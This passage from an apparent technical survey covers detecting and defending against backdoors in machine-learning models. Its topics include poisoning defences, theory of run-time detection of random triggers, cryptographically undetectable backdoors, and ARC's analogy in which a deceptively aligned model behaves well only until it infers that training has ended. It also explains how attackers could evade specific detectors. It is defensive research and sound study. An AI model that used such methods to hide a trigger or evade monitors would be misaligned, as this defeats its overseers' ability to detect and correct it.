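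For language models, a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training text, so that the trigger appears when the model writes freely. Khilar cites a result in which the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of only the memorisation step, on a model with a semantic trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's free writing was related to the trigger, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor.

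### Testing the strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues choose an assumption that they think a successful attacker will find hard to violate, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) measure how firmly a trained model gives examples with a certain feature their listed label, when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature at k is the effect of one more such example:

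s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The defender trains many models, each on a random fraction α of the data. If p examples in the full data carry the trigger, each model is trained on about αp of them. The defender assumes that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger by some fixed margin than any other feature shared by p examples.

They give two reasons for assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature. A working backdoor must have a low g(0) and a high g(p), so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. And if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. Given this assumption and a good enough linear estimate of each training example's influence, they prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they use an approximate search.

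They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. Removing the most suspicious 10% of examples (20% in one case) and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

An attacker who knows the assumption can exploit a gap in the first reason. A working backdoor guarantees that g rises steeply somewhere, but the defender measures the slope only at αp. One of the eight attacks exposed this gap by accident. It poisoned 5% of the 50,000 training images, so a model trained on half the data was trained on about 1,250 poisoned images. At that number g had levelled off, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Ranking the images by estimated strength separated poisoned from clean ones with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 30% of the data,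 each model was trained on about 750 poisoned images, g was still rising, and the score went up to 0.99.

The researchers could see the failure because they knew which images they had poisoned. A real defender would have to try several fractions without that check, and training the extra networks takes a lot of compute. An attacker could add still more poison so that g levels off sooner, though this uses up the poisoning budget and makes the poison easier to notice by other means. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew their method.

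Their second reason doesn't protect the defender either. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the method removes examples that contain the natural feature and may leave the attacker's trigger in place.

### What a defence is worth without a proof

Many attackers will not or cannot adapt. If nine in ten attacks reuse a published method and a defence stops all of those, it prevents 90% of attacks but guarantees nothing about the rest. That share may shrink once the defence is widely used and attackers have more reason to study it.

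Some attackers lack the necessary access. The two attackers that beat Khilar's detector completely both controlled how the model was trained. Somebody who can only slip documents into another company's training data would have to rely on something closer to ordinary backdoors. The detector found those every time, but in tests that put the trigger in one training example in eight, which is far more than many poisoners could manage. Computing an alternative trigger for an image also requires a copy of the model or something close to it, which is easy to get when the weights are public.

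Evasion can also make an attack easier to notice. *BaDExpert* (2023) tests its run-time detector against an attacker who knows the detector and switches to a different trigger when using the backdoor. The new trigger had to be larger to evade detection more successfully.

Adaptive attacks sometimes fail. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a training method that exploits networks' tendency to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. An attack designed to slow that learning succeeded 99.99% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 0% of the time on a defended one. But the same people designed the defence and the attack, and someone with more reason to break the defence might do better.

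Combining defences makes attacks even harder, because the attacker has to violate several assumptions at once. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that this works against attacks built to break a single assumption, such as a limit on the trigger's size. Reese and colleagues recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and monitoring behaviour, partly because nobody can yet be certain that a backdoor has been completely removed.

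A defender can also limit what a model can do, which requires no assumption about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that even a perfectly backdoored model cannot send out a secret if the surrounding software gives it no network path, or delete a file it can only read. But these limits cannot prevent a harmful answer that the model has permission to give, such as approving a bad loan.

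## Detecting a trigger that was drawn at random

Most practical defences assume something about what a trigger looks like or what traces it leaves in the network. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is drawn at random rather than chosen by the attacker. It may be any input, and the attacker may rewrite the model in any way that leaves its behaviour almost unchanged. Under this assumption, they prove, up to a constant factor, how well the best possible run-time detector can do.

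### The rules of the game

The inputs are strings of n bits, and every function in the class F labels each input 0 or 1. If a model has richer output, the Alignment Research Center's companion post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests reading that output one bit at a time.

The defender first fixes a detector, which the attacker can study. The game then has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and a clean function f from F.
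2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
4. A fair coin decides what the detector receives, either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f\* with the trigger x\*.
5. The detector accepts or rejects. It should accept the clean pair and reject the backdoored one.

The backdoored function must be *ε-valid*, which means that it meets two conditions:

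P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for a random x from D, and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The first condition makes the two functions disagree too rarely for ordinary testing to detect. The second requires the backdoor to work on the trigger. If the detector receives an f\* that violates either condition, the defender wins whatever the detector outputs. ε limits the attacker, so a smaller ε makes the defender's task easier.

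The detector gets the full description of the function it has to judge, which may be f or f\*. It also gets ε and can draw any number of random inputs from D, each labelled by that function. Since the function may be f\*, no label is guaranteed to be clean. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

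Christiano and colleagues consider run-time detection sufficient when the attacker can alter the model only once, because a detector works much like a repair that the defender makes afterwards.

The theorem below requires the attacker to choose the clean function f before seeing the trigger x\*. Consider the class of functions that each label exactly one string 1. If the attacker sees x\* first, no detector can do better than random guessing, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1. The two functions used in that attack disagree on 2 of the 2ⁿ strings, so the backdoor is ε-valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ, which is about one input in 537 million for n = 30. If the attacker has to choose f first, the theorem limits the failure rate for the same class and the same ε to about 3 in 100 million.

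### How confident the best detector can be

Let d be the VC dimension of F. The main theorem gives the highest confidence with which F is ε-defendable, when the detector has unlimited computing time:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The symbol Θ means that the failure rate equals dε up to constant factors. In the proof, one detector wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no detector can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, unless that bound is below 1/2, which guessing always achieves. The best guaranteed probability of winning therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

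For a class with VC dimension 100, the two bounds give these failure rates:

| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Some detector fails at most | Every detector can fail at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% (guessing) | 49.5% |

The bounds differ by a factor of about 30, so they don't determine the exact failure rate, but they do show how it scales. If the VC dimension doubles, the attacker's allowance has to halve for the guarantee to stay the same.

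### Relearning from small samples

A defender who knew the clean label of the input could compare it with the label from the received function and reject if the two differed. The detector in the proof tries to predict the clean label, using the received function as a source of training examples. These examples are fairly good because even a backdoored function agrees with the clean one on nearly all random inputs.

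The prediction method comes from David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Given m − 1 random labelled examples and one new random input, it predicts the new label with an error rate of at most d/m, whatever the distribution and whichever function in the class supplied the labels. The detector uses it as follows:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and label them with the received function.
2. Predict the label of the suspect input from these examples.
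3. Repeat the first two steps r times, with fresh examples each time.
4. Reject if more than half of the r predictions differ from the received function's own label for the suspect input.

Christiano and colleagues adapted this scheme from a theorem about poisoned training data by Hanneke and colleagues. They set m to 1/(5ε), rounded up. With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, each sample has 20,000 examples, and each prediction has an error rate of at most about 100/20,000, or 0.5%.

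Suppose first that the detector receives the clean function. Then all the labels are right, and on average at most 0.5% of the predictions are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so more than half of the votes are wrong with probability at most 1%, or 2d/m in general. Taking more votes does not lower this bound, because some inputs may be so hard that almost every sample leads to the wrong prediction.

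If the detector receives the backdoored function, a vote can go wrong for two reasons:

- **The sample contains a bad label.** Each of the 20,000 examples has a chance of at most 0.00001 of being an input on which f and f\* disagree, so at most one sample in five contains such an input.
- **The prediction fails anyway.** Even with every label taken from the clean function, the method sometimes predicts the wrong label for the trigger.

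If half of the votes are wrong, either bad labels or failed predictions must account for at least a quarter of all votes. Bad labels affect at most a fifth of samples on average, and the samples are independent. The affected share therefore reaches a quarter with probability at most e^(−r/200) by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to be from its expected value. With 2,000 votes, this probability is below 0.005%. Failed predictions reach a quarter of the votes with probability at most 4d/m, or 2%, by Markov's inequality.

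The coin makes the clean and backdoored cases equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most the average of 1% and 2%, which is 3d/m, or 1.5%, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of votes grows.

The samples have to be small so that most of them contain no bad labels. With 100,000 examples in each, the prediction error would fall to 0.1%, but up to 63% of the samples could contain a bad label. Most votes might then favour the attacker, and taking more votes would only make the wrong verdict more likely. Even with small samples, a detector that takes 2,000 votes draws 40 million labelled examples to judge one input. The prediction method also takes exponential time, so a defender with limited computing power needs a faster one.

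The trigger's randomness matters only for the 2% term. Whether a prediction fails with clean labels depends on f, the trigger and the sample, not on f\*. The attacker fixed f before the trigger was drawn at random from D, so the trigger is an ordinary random input to f and the method's guarantee applies. The attacker can tailor f\* to the trigger, but this affects only the bad labels, which ε limits for every trigger.

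### Why no detector can do much better

For the other half of the theorem, Christiano and colleagues describe an attacker that no detector can beat. The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters, assigns probability ε to each of d − 1 of them, and assigns the remaining probability to the last. The attacker then labels each of the d − 1 inputs by a coin toss, labels the last one 0, and picks a clean function with those labels, which exists because the class shatters the set.

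If the trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs, the attacker flips only that input's label. This changes the labels of exactly a fraction ε of inputs, so the backdoor is valid. Flipping one entry in a list of coin tosses gives another equally likely list. The detector therefore receives a random labelling and a random input with or without the backdoor, and it can only guess.

If the trigger is the input set aside, the attacker has no valid backdoor, and the detector can safely accept. The detector has to guess only when the trigger is one of the other d − 1 inputs, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and half of its guesses are wrong. With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, that probability is 0.099%, so the detector fails about 0.05% of the time. This attacker uses a random clean function, although the rules require a single one. But a detector that fails at this rate on average over the labellings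 must fail at least as often for one of them, and the attacker can choose that one.

Relearning fails against this attacker because the labels of the other 99 inputs carry no information about the trigger's label. But with threshold functions, a few labels on either side of an input usually determine its label.

### Averaging over similar functions

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give a second detector, which does not relearn the function. It looks at functions similar to the one it received and checks what label they give the suspect input. The distance |f − h| between two functions is the probability that they disagree on a random input from D. The defender starts with a prior P, which assigns a weight to every function in the class, and reweights it around the received function f′:

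Q(h) is proportional to P(h) · e^(−m|h − f′|).

This is called a Boltzmann distribution, after the formula in physics that gives high-energy states exponentially less weight. The exponential is roughly the probability that h and f′ agree on m random inputs, so m acts like a sample size, and a larger m concentrates the distribution more tightly around f′. The detector draws one function h from this distribution and rejects the suspect input if h and f′ label it differently.

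An attacker who replaces f with f\* moves the centre of the distribution by at most ε. Every function's distance from the centre therefore changes by at most ε, and its weight changes by a factor of at most e^(mε). A function's probability is its weight divided by the total weight, which also changes by at most this factor. So no function's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(2mε).

With m = 20,000 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is e^0.4, or about 1.5. If draws centred on f give the wrong label at some input 0.1% of the time, draws centred on f\* give the wrong label there at most 0.15% of the time. This bound holds at every input, including one the attacker picked after studying both functions, so a small change to the function cannot make the detector unreliable at an input where it was reliable.

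An attacker who chose the trigger could still look for an input on which the detector's uncertainty was already high. Suppose the functions are thresholds on the line from 0 to 1, with all inputs and all cut-offs equally likely. For m = 20,000, the detector draws functions whose cut-offs are on average about 0.00005 from the received one. The attacker picks a trigger just above the clean cut-off and moves the cut-off barely past it. About half of the detector's draws then have cut-offs on each side of the trigger, so the detector misses it half the time. A random trigger rarely allows this, because it lands within ε of the cut-off only 2 times in 100,000. Detection of a random trigger depends on the detector's average uncertainty over inputs, which is 0.005% in this example.

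For a class of VC dimension d, a well-chosen prior and m = 1/ε keep the failure rate within a constant factor of dε·log(1/(dε)). One such prior makes the labels of m random inputs as unpredictable as possible. The guarantee holds for any clean function, even one the prior gives little weight. The extra logarithm comes from the method, since Christiano and colleagues prove that no argument based on this stability bound can remove it. They compare the Boltzmann distribution to a learner's beliefs after seeing examples with some wrong labels, which always leave a little doubt.

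They still consider this approach more promising than relearning for real backdoors. It needs one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and a defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the weights of the received network. The defender can also estimate how unsure the detector is around the received function, and may get a better guarantee than the worst case. These arguments are speculative, and the appendix contains no experiments.

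### Triggers that are only partly random

A real attacker may have only partial control over the trigger. Christiano and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their proof for the voting detector extends to it with one change, shown below.

Suppose the trigger comes from a distribution that makes no input more than K times as likely as D does. An attacker who looks at K random inputs and keeps the most convenient one satisfies this limit, because the chance of keeping a given input is at most the sum of its chances in the K draws. An attacker who can confine the trigger to a favourable set that makes up 1/K of ordinary inputs also satisfies it. The attacker must still fix the clean function before any of these draws.

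Let e(x) be the probability that a prediction fails at input x when every label in the sample is clean. Averaged over D, e(x) is at most d/m. Averaged over the new distribution it is at most K·d/m, because no input counts for more than K times its old weight. The three parts of the error bound change as follows:

- When the detector receives the clean function, the bound stays at 2d/m, since the trigger plays no part.
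- The chance that bad labels spoil a quarter of the votes stays at e^(−r/200), since the samples still come from D.
- The chance that predictions fail in a quarter of the votes rises from 4d/m to at most 4K·d/m.

Averaging the error bounds for the clean and backdoored cases gives (1 + 2K)·d/m, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of votes grows. For K = 1 this is the original 3d/m. Ignoring the vanishing term, with d = 100 and samples of size m = 20,000, the bound rises from 1.5% at K = 1 to 10.5% at K = 10, where it is the average of at most 1% false alarms and at most 20% missed triggers. At K = 50 the bound exceeds 50%, so it no longer guarantees better performance than random guessing.

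These figures are upper limits, and the true error may be far lower. But the true error can also grow with K. If all the prediction errors fall on the same 0.5% of inputs, an attacker who can confine the trigger to the worst tenth of inputs hits one of them 5% of the time. To restore a bound of 1.5% at K = 10, the defender would need an ε seven times smaller.

The theorem therefore tolerates a modest bias in the trigger, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who designs the trigger. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square may have zero probability of appearing among ordinary photographs, in which case the theorem does not apply for any finite K.

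### Deceptive alignment

The research grew out of a concern about AI systems that nobody has sabotaged. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current methods of training AI systems to behave well are good at improving average behaviour but give little assurance about the worst case. One possible failure is deceptive alignment, in which a system cooperates only while it detects signs of training.

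In ARC's analogy, the distribution D is the training distribution, and the clean function f is a model that cooperates everywhere. The backdoored function f\* is the deceptive model. The trigger, which ARC calls a *defection trigger*, is an input that reveals to the model that training is over. The training process takes the attacker's place. Nobody expects f and D to be the worst possible in practice, but ARC lets the attacker choose them because it is hard to say much about either in advance.

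Run-time detection suits this problem, since developers can monitor a model while it is in use. The theorem also looks encouraging at first, because ARC thinks it reasonable to assume its condition for detection, that ε is small compared with 1/d. If the deceptive and cooperative models disagreed on much more than a fraction 1/d of training inputs, training would often expose the bad behaviour and correct it. This argument assumes that the size of the training set is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

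The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, a failure bound of 1.5% would therefore require the two models to disagree on at most one input in a trillion, and each vote would need 200 billion examples. ARC replies that computationally demanding procedures may have efficient approximations that work well in practice, and that networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests. A detector based on learning would then need fewer examples too.

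The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious difficulty. In the game, the detector avoids the trigger by drawing fresh samples that are unlikely to contain anything the attacker changed. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, not on a random draw. *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal notes on this kind of detection, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only if the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. Random training data would almost never include those factors, so K would be enormous.

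ARC also expects that relearning could reproduce the problem. The defender would train new models on similar data, using a process similar to the one that made the first model deceptive. If the new models misbehaved on the same inputs, their votes would match the suspect model's output and the detector would accept it.

Relearning is a form of *regularization*, which means favouring functions that are simpler or more typical of their class. The voting detector works because an f\* that differs from f on very few inputs has to be an atypical member of the class, and relearning tends to produce a more typical one. But a deceptive model need not be atypical. ARC worries that many forms of regularization might favour deception, because a strategy of pursuing goals across situations may be more general than a collection of separate good habits. The same objection applies to the Boltzmann detector,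 but Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising, partly because it might detect strange behaviour in the original function as well as changes to it. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which examine how a model computes its output.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports tests of related detectors, which use a language model's internal features to flag inputs unlike those in training. Some detectors did this well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

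### Other limits on the attacker

Without some limit on the attacker, the defender cannot win, and the random trigger is a limit that training does not obey. ARC proposes four replacements:

- The trigger must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check, but the attacker may otherwise choose it.
- The clean function must be one that somebody learned from a dataset.
- The attacker has limited computing power.
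- The defender can see a record of the attacker's computations.

The first would come closest to a model that misbehaves only after inferring that it is no longer in training. *MAD Agenda* sketches another version without a random draw, in which the defender gives each function a list of inputs to distrust. The lists must include the inputs on which similar functions disagree. For example, a function's list could contain every input on which its output differs from the majority output of a group made up of itself and the functions close to it.

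The notes include an example where this rule fails. Four functions label twelve inputs. They label the first six 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001 respectively, and they all label the last six 0. Each function differs from the next in three labels, and the last also differs from the first in three, while functions two places apart differ in six. If functions count as close when they differ in at most three labels, each has two neighbours. On each of the first six inputs, exactly one neighbour disagrees with the function, so there is never a majority against it and its list stays empty. An attacker can still swap the function for a neighbour and change three labels.

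No detector could do better than chance on those six inputs if the clean function was equally likely to be any of the four. For a given trigger, the attacker's swap pairs up the four functions, so the backdoored function is also equally likely to be any of the four. This is consistent with the theorem, because the class has VC dimension 2 and, with all inputs equally likely, the swap needs ε = 1/4, which is far too large for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

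If the clean function must come from a dataset and the attacker may alter part of that dataset, the problem becomes one of data poisoning. Kaneko has since analysed a version in which the attacker chooses the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, but the rule may influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs the backdoor has then learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the backdoored model applies it. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

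Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the key meant solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's theorem does not require the trigger to be random, but the defender must have representative examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. Such examples may be available only after an attack or through deliberate testing, so the result offers little protection against the first use of a backdoor. The theorem also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or design the poisoned inputs around the secret rule, whereas Christiano and colleagues let the attacker change the function in any way.

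Głuch and colleagues consider limits on computing power in a setting where the attacker chooses a batch of inputs for a task with a fixed distribution. They prove that a low VC dimension is also enough for a defence in this setting, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The defender may raise an alarm if the batch does not look like ordinary data, which stops the attacker from filling it with inputs the classifier gets wrong.

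For richer tasks, giving the defender more computing power than the attacker is not enough. Głuch and colleagues construct a task, based on encrypted data, in which an attacker with resources of about 1/ε defeats every defender with resources below roughly 1/ε², where ε is the classifier's error rate. Unlike in ordinary classification, one input in this task can have many correct outputs. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Głuch and Goldwasser, 2025) also studies a game between a defender and an attacker with limited resources.

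Access to the attacker's computations could help a detector a great deal. Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor from any detector with limited computing time. But the hiding relies on a secret key, and a detector with the key could easily find the trigger. For deceptive alignment, the equivalent of the key would be a record of training, which developers have.

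A customer who buys a model usually has no such record. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes how the supplier could instead prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure, with an honest party supplying the random numbers. The customer would not have to see the computation. Such proofs still require too much computation for large models, and they do not show that the training data were free of poison. They would not rule out deceptive alignment either, because a model that became deceptive through ordinary training would come with a valid proof.

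## What a defender with limited computing power can detect

The voting detector needs exponential time, which no real defender has. Christiano and colleagues therefore study the same game, in which the trigger is drawn at random, but restrict the detector to polynomial time.

A class of functions on n-bit inputs is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here ε is the share of inputs whose labels the attacker may change. Without the cap on ε, almost no class would qualify, because the best attacker beats even a detector with unlimited computing power at a rate of at least ½(d − 1)ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

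Under this cap, a detector with unlimited time can handle every class that the definition covers. Christiano and colleagues consider only functions with descriptions of polynomial length. If R bits can describe any function in a class, the class has at most 2^R members. Shattering d inputs takes 2^d functions, so d is at most R, and the voting detector fails at most 15Rε of the time. This is below δ when ε is below δ/(15R). So if a class is not efficiently defendable, the only obstacle is computing time.

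### Detection with and without learning

The defender can make the detector fast by keeping the voting scheme and replacing the slow prediction method with an efficient PAC learner, with its error and failure probability both set to δ/12. Each prediction on a random input is then wrong with probability at most δ/6. Averaged over the clean and backdoored cases, voting triples this bound to δ/2, and slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes keep the remaining risk below another δ/2.

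Threshold functions illustrate how much data this requires. For δ = 1%, the learner needs error and failure probabilities of 1/1,200, which takes about 9,340 examples. The detector takes 922 votes, each using a new sample of that size, so it needs about 8.6 million labelled examples to judge one input. An ordinary computer can handle this easily. At most one sample in five may contain a bad label, so ε can be no larger than about 1 in 46,700.

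The converse fails, at least in the *random oracle model*, an idealised setting in which every program can consult the same enormous table of coin tosses. Christiano and colleagues use the table to define a class with one function for each n-bit key K. Each function labels an input x by looking up the coin toss filed under K followed by x.

For this class, the labels in a learner's sample don't help it predict any other label unless it finds the key, and there are 2ⁿ keys to try. But detection is trivial, because the detector can accept everything. Functions with different keys disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't switch to one that differs only rarely from the clean function. With n = 20 and all inputs equally likely, there are about 550 billion pairs of functions, and almost certainly every pair disagrees on more than 49% of inputs.

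A class in which no backdoor is possible is a rather trivial counterexample, so Christiano and colleagues also give a richer one. Each function may override its random label at one input, and its description specifies that input. The attacker can always plant a backdoor by placing the override at the trigger. Learning is still infeasible, but the detector can read the description and reject the suspect input if it is the overridden one.

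Outside the random oracle model, the table would take up exponential space, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, a keyed function whose outputs only look random could replace the table. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. The proof in the random oracle model does not carry over directly, because two keys might produce very similar functions.

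### Why no fast detector works for all circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Polynomial-size circuits can carry out any computation that finishes in polynomial time, including running a neural network. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist.

One tool is a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. A pseudorandom function C_K has a secret key K. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key who has limited computing power. The function is puncturable if the holder of K can make a punctured key that gives the right output everywhere except at one chosen input x\*. The output at x\* still looks random to someone with limited computing power who has only the punctured key. One-way functions are enough to build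 this tool.

The other is an *indistinguishability obfuscator*, which rewrites a circuit into a scrambled one with the same behaviour. If two circuits of equal size behave identically, nobody with limited computing power can tell which one a scrambled circuit came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

In the proof, the attacker makes all inputs equally likely and draws a random key K. The clean function f is a scrambled version of C_K. After the trigger x\* is drawn at random, the attacker builds a circuit that uses the punctured key on every input except x\*, where it returns a stored bit, the opposite of C_K(x\*). The backdoored function f\* is a scrambled version of this circuit and differs from f only at x\*, one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

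The detector has to tell the clean pair (f, x) from the backdoored pair (f\*, x\*). The proof connects them through a third function, g, which is built like f\* but stores the correct bit.

1. **(f, x) and (f, x\*) look alike.** Each consists of f and a random input that is independent of f, because the attacker fixed f before chance drew the trigger. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution.
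2. **(f, x\*) and (g, x\*) look alike.** The functions f and g give every input the same label, so the obfuscator hides the difference in how they compute it.
3. **(g, x\*) and (f\*, x\*) look alike.** These differ only in whether the stored bit is the correct one or its opposite. To somebody with the punctured key the correct bit looks like a coin toss, and a reversed coin toss is still a coin toss. A detector that noticed the reversal could be turned into a method for guessing C_K(x\*) from the punctured key, which puncturing rules out.

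A polynomial-time detector can therefore beat guessing only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse polynomial. With unlimited computing time, the voting detector would fail less than once in 10²² games for n = 100 and circuits that take a million bits to describe.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the clean function in the proof would be useless as a classifier because its labels look random. A detector might still work on the networks that people train in practice. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

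### Checking how a decision tree reached its answer

For decision trees, a defender can do much better than relearning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Its size is its number of leaves. Suppose every tree in the class has at most s leaves and all inputs are equally likely.

The detector follows the suspect input down the tree to a leaf and counts the number k of different bits tested along the path. A random input reaches that leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The detector rejects the suspect input if this probability is at most δ/s. With s = 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, it rejects when k is 17 or more.

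The tree has too few leaves to produce many false alarms. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, each would receive at most one input in 100,000, so together they would receive at most 1% of inputs.

The detector seldom misses a trigger. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the clean tree and at depth k in the backdoored tree, the two paths together fix at most j + k bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of all inputs reach both leaves. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, just as they do on the trigger, so a valid backdoor needs 2^−(j+k) ≤ ε. The attacker fixed the clean tree before the trigger was known, so j is at most 16 with probability at least 99%. When it is, and ε is below δ²/s², here one in ten billion, k must be at least 18, so the detector rejects the trigger.

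This check uses no labelled examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for learning such trees from uniformly random examples. However, a defender who holds the tree can choose which inputs to have labelled, which makes efficient learning possible. Relearning the tree would therefore also work, but it would require many more evaluations.

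The argument depends on the input bits being independent. Suppose the first two bits almost always agree. A leaf that requires the first bit to be 1 and the second to be 0 can be shallow, yet hardly any inputs reach it. An attacker could then change the label at that leaf while affecting very few inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it exploits how a function computes its output on the suspect input. The depth check is mechanistic, but the voting detector is not, because it uses only the function's labels. A natural generalisation to Boolean formulas would check every gate as the formula processes the suspect input, and reject the input if any gate receives a combination of values that is rare for random inputs.

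Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this idea. Write AND as multiplication, and let the clean function on four bits be f = x₃x₄. The backdoored function is

f\* = ((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃.

f\* multiplies out to x₁x₂x₃ OR x₃x₄, so it differs from f only on the input 1110. The same nesting works for any number of bits n, with a trigger made of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. For every n, each gate in the nested formula receives every combination of values with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so the trigger doesn't look unusual. But in the multiplied-out version, the trigger makes the term x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ equal to 1, which a random input does only about once in 537 million times when n = 30.

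The obfuscation proof implies that even if a defender rewrites a circuit before watching its gates, no efficient rewriting can expose the triggers in all polynomial-size circuits. Rewriting might work for a weaker class. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from input to output grows only as the logarithm of n, are efficiently defendable. These circuits can compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, and nobody can learn them efficiently if the number-theoretic problem of computing discrete cube roots is hard. A positive answer would give Christiano and colleagues a natural example of a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, which they lack.

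### Inspecting a model without a suspect input

An inspector has to judge the model before any trigger arrives, which makes a backdoor easier to hide. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable, relative to a training algorithm, if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from one that the algorithm would honestly have produced. They show that attackers can plant such backdoors in every kind of model when the inspector has only black-box access, and in some simple networks even when the inspector has white-box access.

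The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get their usual label. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the attacker's label instead.

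An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to tell the backdoored model from the original. Reading the model's code does not help anyone find an input that triggers the backdoor, and seeing the attack used does not help either, because a signature on one input does not work for another. In the bank example, a customer who had bought one altered loan application could not use it to work out a second. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

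No black-box inspector can find this backdoor, but the code contains the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from a white-box inspector. A white-box defender who finds the check can easily catch the backdoor at run time by running the check on every input and rejecting those with valid signatures.

Light retraining may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that computes the same function, is only one layer deeper, and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A defender who tried to retrain the converted network would, however, notice that it was not changing.

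Goldwasser and colleagues use networks with *random Fourier features* to hide a backdoor from white-box inspectors. The trainer draws the weights of such a network's single hidden layer at random and then trains only the output weights. The attacker follows this procedure on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered weights look like draws from a normal distribution, but along one secret direction they cluster in evenly spaced bands. Adding a secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every feature, and therefore the classifier's label.

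Finding the layers without knowing the direction is a version of the *continuous learning with errors* problem. An efficient method for it would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, based on how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

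The secret vector, unlike a signature, is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to recover the vector and use the backdoor too. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, add that a defender who keeps logs might notice the same offset recurring across unrelated inputs.

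### Certifying a supplied model as robust

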